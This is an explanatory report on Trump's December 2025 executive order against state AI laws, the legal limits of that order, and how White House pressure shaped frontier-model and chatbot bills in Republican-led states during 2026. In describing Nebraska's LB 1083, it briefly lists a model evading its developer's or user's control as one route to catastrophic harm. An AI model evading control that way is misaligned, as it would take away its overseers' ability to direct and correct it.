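# AI laws passed by Republican-led states in 2026 after Trump's order against state AI regulation

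## What the December 2025 order did and what it could not do

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and to discourage states from passing more. Congress had passed no general AI law, so state legislatures had written their own rules on deepfakes, discrimination by software, child safety and the practices of large AI developers. The White House and much of the technology industry wanted one national rule, while many state officials, including Republicans, wanted to keep their own. Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa and other Republican-led states still passed AI laws in 2026, most of them about chatbots and children.

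A Republican-led state is one with a Republican governor and a Republican legislative majority. Nebraska counts because its single, officially nonpartisan chamber has a Republican majority. Some of these states had AI laws before 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs executive order to block "excessive" state AI regulations* named Texas and Utah, along with Colorado and California, as the four states with broad rules. Tennessee had the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

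### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when the federal law has no such wording but its structure and purpose leave no room for the state law. Sometimes federal rules cover a whole field, as they do in nuclear safety. More often the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Judges look above all to the purpose of Congress. In areas that states have long regulated, such as health and safety, judges have often presumed that Congress did not mean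 to displace state law, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

Preemption starts from a federal law, and an executive order is only an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the think tank LawAI, that the order does not preempt any state AI law, could not do so, and does not claim to, though headlines suggested otherwise. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given it the power.

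### Two refusals in Congress

In the spring of 2025, before Trump's order, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into his tax and spending bill. The original provision would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws and would not have replaced them with federal rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lawmakers later changed it so that only states that complied with the moratorium could receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

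*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the moratorium failed. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress opposing it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with exemptions for child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Blackburn backed out and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed, and hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

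The second attempt never reached a recorded vote of that kind. Supporters wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators released the bill's text without it on December 7. The next morning, StateScoop reported, Trump promised an executive order that would create "one rulebook". He signed it on December 11.

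### The order, section by section

The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine short sections. The first lists three complaints: fifty different regimes burden companies, some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and some regulate beyond their own borders. Section 2 says in a single sentence that the United States will sustain its lead in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", and this is the test for every state law. The next six sections assign the work. Where the order sets a deadline in days, the dates below are counted from the signing.

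| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Statute cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | None |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review their discretionary grants | None | None |
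| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deception | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45 |
| 8 | The president's AI and science advisers | Draft a law for Congress | None | None |

The AI Litigation Task Force is a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with section 2 of the order. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

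Several other instructions depend on the Commerce Department's list. At a minimum, the department has to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The first category points to Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order singles out. The order's theory is that a model produces false results when it adjusts them to avoid disparate effects on protected groups.

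The disclosure language could apply to frontier model bills, which require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans or report serious incidents. California had enacted one, SB 53. A draft of the order that leaked in November attacked SB 53 by name and mocked the idea of catastrophic risk from AI. The signed version omitted both passages, and Bullock then called it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

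States on the list could lose federal money. Commerce must declare them ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD is a federal grant program for building internet networks, and non-deployment funds are what remains after construction. Other agencies must determine whether they can attach a similar condition to their discretionary grants. If they do, a state that already has a disfavored law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

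The FCC, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, has to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days start only when Commerce publishes the list, and Commerce missed its own deadline, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* noted. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has to explain when a state law requiring changes to truthful outputs would force a company to violate the federal ban on deception. Two White House advisers have to draft a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws, which the order cannot do by itself.

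### Where the exemptions sit

The order protects categories of state law only in that draft statute. Under section 8(b), the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on three named subjects and "other topics as shall be determined". The named subjects are "child safety protections", "State government procurement and use of AI", and "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The last of these leaves states authority over data centers but lets Congress loosen ordinary permit rules.

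Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exemptions. Under the order's text, the Justice Department may therefore sue a state over a child safety law, Commerce may list that law as onerous, and the state may lose grant money for it. The words "otherwise lawful" would not help a state whose law the Attorney General considers unconstitutional. Section 9 adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a state could not enforce the exemptions in court even if they were broader.

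Child safety laws instead had a spoken assurance from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He promised at the signing that the administration would not push back on "kids safety", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*. Some press accounts confused this assurance with the text of the order. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* reported that the order "does not seek to preempt" child safety laws, which is true of the recommendation to Congress but leaves out the lawsuits and the grants. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center accused Sacks of deliberately misleading Republican governors' offices on this point.

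The accusation about motive is hard to test, but it rests on a correct reading of the text, one that Bullock shares. The best reply came from right-leaning commentators, who expected agencies to use their discretion to leave child safety laws alone. That was politically plausible. The leaked draft had not mentioned children, and *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), a client memo from the law firm Gibson Dunn, attributed the added exemptions to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. The administration had just given way on the wording, so it had little reason to sue over a chatbot law for minors.

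Discretion has two weaknesses as protection, though. First, the order doesn't define "child safety." Bullock noted that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as measures for children, which would give officials a reason not to spare a law just because it carries that label. Second, the officials can change. The order requires agencies to consult the holder of Sacks's post at nearly every step, and by May 2026 *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) was calling Sacks the former AI czar.

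### The lawsuits

How much the missing exemptions matter depends on whether the order's threats would survive in court. The Task Force's main constitutional argument relies on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law.

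Discrimination against out-of-state companies is the stronger ground for a challenge, but it hardly fits state AI laws, which generally apply to any company that serves the state's residents, wherever it is based. The argument that a law burdens interstate commerce too heavily comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that growers pack their cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, an even-handed law fails only if that burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in September 2025, saying that proposals such as New York's frontier model bill, the RAISE Act, would cost companies everywhere a great deal and were unlikely to make New Yorkers much safer.

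Bullock answers that this is the kind of policy judgment judges usually leave to legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the cantaloupe rule. The Supreme Court also narrowed the grounds for such challenges in 2023, when it upheld a California animal welfare law that affected pork producers across the country in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Gibson Dunn concluded that a similar theory about AI models was unlikely to succeed, and that courts were unlikely to suspend state laws during litigation.

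An older line of cases helps the administration more. In the early years of the internet, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because websites could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so the law in effect applied nationwide. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* traces how that premise weakened. Companies can now locate users, verify their ages and switch features off state by state, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in a decision that acknowledged how far the internet had changed. That was a free speech case, so it does not settle the commerce question, but it makes it harder to argue that a state chatbot rule forces a company to redesign its product nationwide. A rule about how a developer trains a model would be harder to confine to one state, because training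 happens once for all users.

Courts could still strike down some state laws. A statute that exempted local developers and burdened out-of-state ones would probably fall. The order names no existing federal regulation that would preempt state AI laws, and companies could have sued on that ground themselves without waiting for the Justice Department. Bullock knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws.

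### The FCC and the FTC

The two commissions have even less legal authority. Under the Communications Act, the FCC regulates telecommunications services but has only incidental power over "information services", which include companies such as Google and Amazon and would ordinarily include AI providers. The agency cannot preempt state law in areas it cannot regulate. Gibson Dunn examined the two provisions that the FCC has treated as sources of preemptive power. One concerns state laws that block telecommunications service, and the other concerns entry and prices in the mobile phone business. Neither mentions anything like a disclosure standard for AI. Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

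An FTC policy statement has no legal force of its own, though it can show companies how the agency plans to enforce the law, and litigants can cite it. The deception theory behind the statement also fits poorly with the Colorado act it was meant for, which defines algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The act could therefore require a false output only if some other valid law already did. Even then, a company that told its customers what it was doing might not be deceiving anyone. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its deception authority to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

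### The money

The grant threat, by contrast, can work without a court ever approving it. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion and set a formula for dividing the money among the states. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, each state receives at least $100 million. A tenth of the total is divided according to each state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas, and the remainder according to its share of all unserved locations, so states with many homes that broadband doesn't reach get more. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, changed the rules in ways that made construction cheaper and withdrew its approval for other uses, such as digital literacy classes. Those changes left more than $21 billion in the pool that the order puts at risk.

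McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, disputes the legal basis for withholding BEAD money over state AI laws. The statute lets NTIA approve a state's spending plan if "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the program. The administration's theory appears to be that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so state AI laws reduce the value of the networks BEAD pays for. McGrail replies that the test concerns how a state will spend the money, not its other laws. If NTIA could refuse a state its share on such grounds, it could override the formula that Congress wrote. It could also punish states for regulating anything else that uses networks, such as cryptocurrency. And the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic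 and political significance or attaches conditions to grants, but the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and so has a side in the dispute. Bullock considered much the same arguments but was more hesitant, writing that "no one knows for sure". The states had a precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island threw out Transportation Department grant conditions requiring recipients to help with immigration enforcement. But Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual rules of judicial review, and the statute requires the reviewing court to affirm them unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that these limits on review do not apply to actions outside the statute.

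The lawyers also disagree about whether the threat is large enough to be unconstitutional coercion. Gibson Dunn stressed that the government may not put "a gun to the head" of states, a phrase from the 2012 Supreme Court decision on the Affordable Care Act. McGrail compared the amounts at stake and doubted that this argument would help. The threat in the 2012 case involved more than 10 percent of a state's budget. West Virginia, among the most exposed states, stood to make a one-time loss of roughly $570 million, about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. McGrail seems right, and a state would do better to argue from the statute.

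The threat of losing BEAD money could worry a legislature even if a court would find the sum too small to be coercive. Gibson Dunn expected the money to change few states' decisions and thought it especially unlikely to change California's. Bullock thought the funding section had more potential than any other to affect state legislation. He quoted an observation Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry had made during the moratorium fight, that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can do without it. Bullock's view is more convincing for Republican-led states, whose politicians also had less to gain from a public fight with Trump. Nor could these states easily settle the matter in court beforehand, because the order mostly told agencies to take later steps, and the government could argue that any suit filed before those steps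 was premature. A state that waited to sue might go years without the money even if it won.

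## January to April 2026: bills that stalled or shrank under White House pressure

The White House could avoid lawsuits by persuading Republican legislators to drop or soften their own bills. By late April 2026 it had tried this in at least six Republican-led states: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs led part of the campaign. That office handles the president's relations with the states. A White House official called the contacts routine coordination, but legislators in several states described them as coercive.

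### What the frontier model bills required

The bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska took their design from California and New York. All three also had provisions on children.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), for example, defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties would have fallen on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Each would have needed a plan explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, and uses outside assessors. The plan would also have had to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the risks of using the model inside the company.

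The bill limited "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model also had to contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

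Under the Nebraska bill, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. It would have to report critical incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life was in danger. Every three months it would send the attorney general a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models. Companies with $25 million in revenue would have to produce similar plans and reports on child safety if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) on the bill lists fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers.

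The bill set no technical standard for models. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the Nebraska and Tennessee bills, told the Nebraska committee that most legislators lack the expertise to write one. He wanted developers to publish their own standards so that the state could hold them to those standards, according to Unicameral Update's *AI safety regulations considered*.

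### Utah: a memo of one sentence

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, sponsored Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. A House committee approved it unanimously.

White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, cited a source who said the officials had proposed no changes and that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy them. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, says the administration is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".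 The memo gives no legal argument and does not mention broadband money. According to Axios, it went to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., although the bill was still in the House.

Days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside on the floor. It never got a final vote, Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing rules that affect national security, and promised more study. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that Republican leaders objected specifically to regulating the development of AI, which they feared would drive companies abroad. Fiefia had already told the House committee that his bill would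 not affect development or micromanage algorithms. Meanwhile, another of his bills, which required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, passed the House with Schultz's support.

This case has the best evidence of federal influence. The bill had no visible trouble in committee, but the state House shelved it within days of the White House opposing it in a memo. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Utah's leaders may already have had doubts, but they did not act on them until the White House intervened.

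A White House official later said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not address the memo. The denial is hard to reconcile with the White House's objection to HB 286, which required child protection plans, unless it objected only to the rest of the bill. If so, it could have asked Fiefia to remove the rest, as it soon did with a senator in Tennessee.

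The memo also angered Republicans elsewhere. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, citing the exemptions in his order, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

### Tennessee: what the White House cut and what the Senate shelved

Tennessee's SB 2171, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, used the same revenue and user thresholds as the Nebraska bill. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on March 24, its sponsor, Republican Ken Yager, defended the whole bill, including its frontier provisions, as a way to protect children. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* contrasts that testimony with his appearance before the Commerce and Labor Committee two weeks later.

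The technology industry used the president's order to argue against the bill. On April 6, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, wrote to the Commerce and Labor Committee in "strong opposition." In testimony for NetChoice, Bos (2026) warned that Tennessee might spend heavily to defend a law that the AI Litigation Task Force could challenge in court. Bos applied the warning to the child safety plans as well, calling them the kind of targeted AI regulation that the White House meant to challenge.

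On April 7 Yager, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was amending the bill "at the suggestion of the White House". He said the new version, which dropped the frontier provisions, "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer. Only chatbots." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April 9 quotes him at length. A week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) still listed plans for catastrophic risks among the bill's requirements, which doesn't match Yager's description.

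Even the reduced bill failed. On April 15 the Senate sent it back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The next day the House passed its companion, HB 1898, by 94 votes to 0, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records. The Senate received the House bill on April 20 but gave it only a first reading, and the legislature adjourned on April 23 without enacting either bill.

The Senate shelved SB 2171 even after Yager had rewritten it to suit the White House, so the phone call does not explain this second failure. Industry lobbying is a plausible cause. NetChoice had opposed the child safety duties too, and there is also evidence, though only indirect, from a dispute over another AI bill, SB 1493. That bill would originally have made it a felony to train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, but the legislature reduced it to a study. In the last hour of the session, Representative Jason Zachary,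 a Republican, accused the Senate of giving in to lobbyists on SB 1493, according to Manchester Times' *School choice, immigration bills mark session's last day*. Time was also short, since the Senate had eight days left when it returned Yager's bill to committee.

### Nebraska: a rival bill and a governor's priorities

At the February 9 hearing on Nebraska's LB 1083, the attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and a group of mothers opposed to addictive media spoke in favor, and nobody spoke against it. The sponsor, Republican Senator Tanya Storer, called the bill a "light approach" and said it complied with Trump's order because the order let states protect minors. The exemption she relied on covers only the order's recommendation to Congress.

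Organized opposition came later, on March 18, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wrote to Storer that the bill wrongly combined frontier safety and child safety in one plan. The association also objected that a revenue threshold makes little sense when a small company's model can be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the bill's logic, though without the threshold Nebraska would have regulated more companies. The association's warning about frivolous lawsuits was weaker, because the bill let employees and job applicants sue over retaliation for reporting a danger but gave the general public no such right.

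The letter instead recommended LB 1185, a chatbot bill by Senator Eliot Bostar. Google, the industry association Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber all testified for it. The bill protected the original developer of a model from liability for violations by other companies' products, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee voted 7 to 0 to send LB 1083 to the floor after replacing its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill, the Saving Human Connection Act. The new text would have required companies with humanlike chatbots to put users' psychological well-being and privacy ahead of profit, and to use age checks to keep minors away from humanlike features. Users and parents could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per incident. If the committee was trying to satisfy the White House, it did so by changing the bill's subject rather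 than by trying to reduce the burden on companies.

Axios reported that White House officials had pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes, but did not say whether they had done so before the committee rewrote the bill. PYMNTS relays the Journal's account that Governor Jim Pillen's staff later talked with the White House and then signaled that keeping the broadband money mattered more than regulating AI. Storer gave up on her original proposal and said she was disappointed "that states are being told to wait". The legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1083 on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Storer also sponsored a study of state and federal AI legislation, and Nebraska passed chatbot rules in a different bill, LB 525.

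There is therefore good evidence that federal pressure helped cause the frontier provisions to fail, though the trade associations wanted the same result and offered legislators an alternative to vote for. Federal pressure explains less of what happened to the Saving Human Connection Act, because that bill allowed private lawsuits, which industry could be expected to oppose.

### Missouri and the $900 million

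Missouri's SB 1012, from Republican Senator Joe Nicola, was a broader AI bill rather than a frontier model bill. It held a person or organization, never the AI system, responsible for any harm the system caused. Courts would decide in each case whether that meant the company that designed the system or the person who used it. The bill also denied AI legal personhood, so an AI system could not own property, marry or serve as an officer of a corporation. Other parts dealt with deepfakes and required disclaimers on political ads that used AI. On the Senate floor, a colleague added age checks for chatbots.

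A bill of that breadth could affect almost any developer, but senators spent much of the debate on broadband. Missouri had a $1.7 billion allocation from BEAD, the federal broadband program, and its approved construction plan would use $814 million, leaving roughly $900 million in non-deployment funds. Senator Jamie Burger, a Republican, read Trump's entire order aloud and asked Nicola to respond, and Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law". Another rural Republican, Jason Bean, said the bill was not worth risking money meant for places that still had poor internet service or none. The Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports these exchanges and quotes Nicola calling the money "the sticking issue".

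After his colleagues stalled the bill, Nicola telephoned Alex Meyer, the White House's intergovernmental affairs director, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal. The White House had not yet needed to lobby Nicola. Nicola said Meyer called the bill overly broad, some of its penalties "a bit steep" and its limits on developers too strict. Nicola disagreed but began an eleventh version and offered to soften the duties on developers. A week later he was still waiting for a promised conference call with the White House's AI policy staff.

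SB 1012 reached the House, where the Committee on Emerging Issues voted it down, Leader Publications reported. So the broadband threat delayed the bill in the Senate but did not stop it there. The threat may have mattered again in the House. Representative Louis Riggs, a Republican, had said that AI restrictions would "literally cost us $900 million". But legislators had other objections too. Burger doubted that a state could regulate a technology that crosses its borders so easily, and Bean worried about innovation. Senator Mary Elizabeth Coleman, also a Republican, objected to "regulation for the sake of regulation", though she liked the age checks for chatbots.

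Most AI bills in Missouri did not get far enough for anyone to block them over money. When Nicola's bill had its hearing, none of the other seven AI bills in the Senate had received one, according to Government Technology. Legislatures let most bills die in any year, so a count of dead AI bills overstates what the White House achieved.

### Louisiana: the governor's office passes on the message

Louisiana legislators had filed nearly 20 AI bills before they understood the risk to the state's broadband money. By the end of March, six legislators had shelved seven bills, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Some, including Republican Representative Vincent Cox, said that Republican Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to. Cox liked his bills on artists' likenesses and employers' use of AI but told the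 Illuminator that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money". Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, gave the same reason for dropping a bill on health insurance decisions.

Senate President Cameron Henry spoke with the White House by phone at least twice, and ALT 92.3 reported that he gave it a list of House and Senate bills to review. Federal officials could now comment on a whole session's AI bills, which went further than anything in Utah or Tennessee. Henry also mentioned other worries, such as unintended effects on health care companies that already used the technology. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, had publicly urged legislators to back off, arguing that regulation would help China. Landry's spokeswoman would not say whether the governor had asked anyone to withdraw a bill. Cox and Luneau made the cause clear in their own words, but the other withdrawals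 could have had several causes.

### Why the pressure mostly spared chatbot bills

The calls and the memo worked because a few people control whether a bill gets a vote. Fiefia had a committee's unanimous support but still needed the majority leader to allow a House vote. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said governors and speakers were at "a choke point in politics" and that the White House could intimidate them.

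The threat to withhold BEAD money worked partly because nobody knew which laws would cause a state to lose it. In February the chief of staff of the NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, said it was trying to narrow the definition of an "onerous" AI law. Its guidance, which states had expected on March 11, was still pending on April 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Without it, legislators could not check whether their bills were safe, so the cautious ones dropped anything doubtful. Nicola pointed out that Texas had passed an AI law and lost nothing. This was a reasonable argument, but rural senators would have risked $900 million by relying on it.

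Chatbot bills for minors carried less of this risk. On March 20 the White House published a national policy framework recommending to Congress that federal law not stop states from protecting children. The Tennessee amendment likewise removed the duties of frontier developers and kept those of chatbot providers. Fiefia and Storer each included child safety in a frontier model bill, but that did not protect the bills. The White House seems to have cared about whether a state was regulating the companies that build the most powerful models.

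Industry support also helped LB 1185. Google and Tech Nebraska could support the bill because it ruled out private lawsuits and shielded model developers. The trade associations did not offer Nebraska or Tennessee a comparable frontier model bill that they would accept.

The protection was incomplete, however. The bills Louisiana legislators shelved included one to limit how chatbots interact with children. By then the House or Senate had unanimously passed three bills against AI-generated sexual images of minors or the use of children's images to train such systems. Legislators evidently felt sure that Trump would accept those three but were less sure about the chatbot bill. Missouri's age checks failed along with the liability bill that senators had attached them to.

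### The March report of stalled bills

Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on March 11, before the Louisiana withdrawals and Yager's amendment, that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI legislation while the White House pressed for a national standard. Its main examples were Utah, whose session had ended on March 6, and Florida, where the House speaker would not take up a bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted. It noted an exception in Indiana, where the governor had signed limits on automated decisions about health claims.

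Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa enacted chatbot laws between March and May. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before and that states seemed largely unrestrained. It also listed Utah among the states that had required AI developers to embed data showing where digital content came from. Utah was one of Bloomberg Government's main examples, but its description of the state's session as ending without passing any of several bills to regulate AI was therefore too sweeping.

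Its finding holds up better for frontier model bills. Those in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska all failed, but the votes suggest that Republican legislators had been willing to pass them. Utah's committee backed its bill unanimously before the memo arrived. In Tennessee, the House Commerce Committee approved the companion bill 20 to 0 on March 25, two weeks before the White House called Yager. In Illinois, which Democrats control, a frontier model bill that also required independent audits passed with nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans.

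Virginia's Democratic majority also shelved or rejected over a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly because it feared losing the threatened broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*.

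## March to May 2026: the chatbot laws of Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa

Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa enacted nearly identical chatbot laws between March 31 and May 3, 2026. All three regulate "conversational AI services", which are programs open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation. Operators, the people or companies that make these chatbots available, must disclose that the chatbot is not human when users might think otherwise, refer suicidal users to crisis services, and take steps to keep sexual and romantic content away from minors who have accounts. The laws apply from July 1, 2027.

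### Votes and signing dates

Idaho's bill, S 1297, met the most resistance. A Senate committee approved it by voice vote on February 20, in an 18-minute meeting that also covered three other proposals. The full Senate amended it on March 17 and passed it 21 to 12 two days later. The House passed it 54 to 12 on March 26. Governor Brad Little signed it on March 31. Trackers give different dates for the signing, but the official history, the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026), records the March 31 signature in an entry dated April 1.

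The history does not record why some legislators voted against the bill, but the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which scores bills by whether they expand government, had opposed it. Writing for the foundation, Miller (2026) scored the bill −2 in *Senate Bill 1297*, taking off one point for new market regulation and another for penalties on nonviolent conduct.

Nebraska's chatbot rules began as Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, which the banking committee approved 8 to 0. On March 10 the committee's chairman, Mike Jacobson, filed an amendment to add the bill to LB 525, a farm data privacy bill he had introduced for Governor Jim Pillen. LB 1185 itself had stalled, and in mid-March Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described it as apparently set to die. The Legislature adopted the amendment on March 24 and passed LB 525 by 49 to 0 on April 10, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). Pillen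 signed it on April 14. The first half of the act covers who may sell data about soil, crops and livestock, and the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act begins at section 12.

Nebraska Governor Jim Pillen signed chatbot rules as part of a bill he had requested, despite whatever the White House had told the state about AI bills.

The Iowa Senate passed SF 2417 by 48 to 0 on February 24, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 2417* (2026), and the House passed it unanimously on April 15. The Office of the Governor of Iowa announced on May 3 that Governor Kim Reynolds had signed it. In its briefing *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026), the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, part of the legislature's own staff, calls it the state's first law to address AI directly. Representative Austin Harris, a Republican, expected more to follow and told colleagues that "at least it's a start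 for now", according to Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor’s signature* (2026).

### The three laws side by side

The table compares the enacted texts of Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026), Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and Iowa's *Senate File 2417*. Many of the duties toward minors cover only "account holders", meaning people with an account or profile for using the chatbot.

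| Subject | Idaho S 1297 | Nebraska LB 525 | Iowa SF 2417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anyone who makes the service available to the public | Same as Idaho | Anyone who "develops and makes" the service available to the public |
| Excluded services | Nine categories: developer and research tools, features of other products, certain video game chatbots, narrow-topic tools, products for businesses, voice assistants, internal tools, services open only to contract customers, and customer service or productivity bots | Seven categories: Idaho's list without video games and contract-only services, and with a customer service exclusion that leaves out productivity tools | Six categories: research tools, features of products not mainly meant to simulate conversation, narrow-topic tools, business bots that help customers buy goods or get services, voice assistants, and internal tools |
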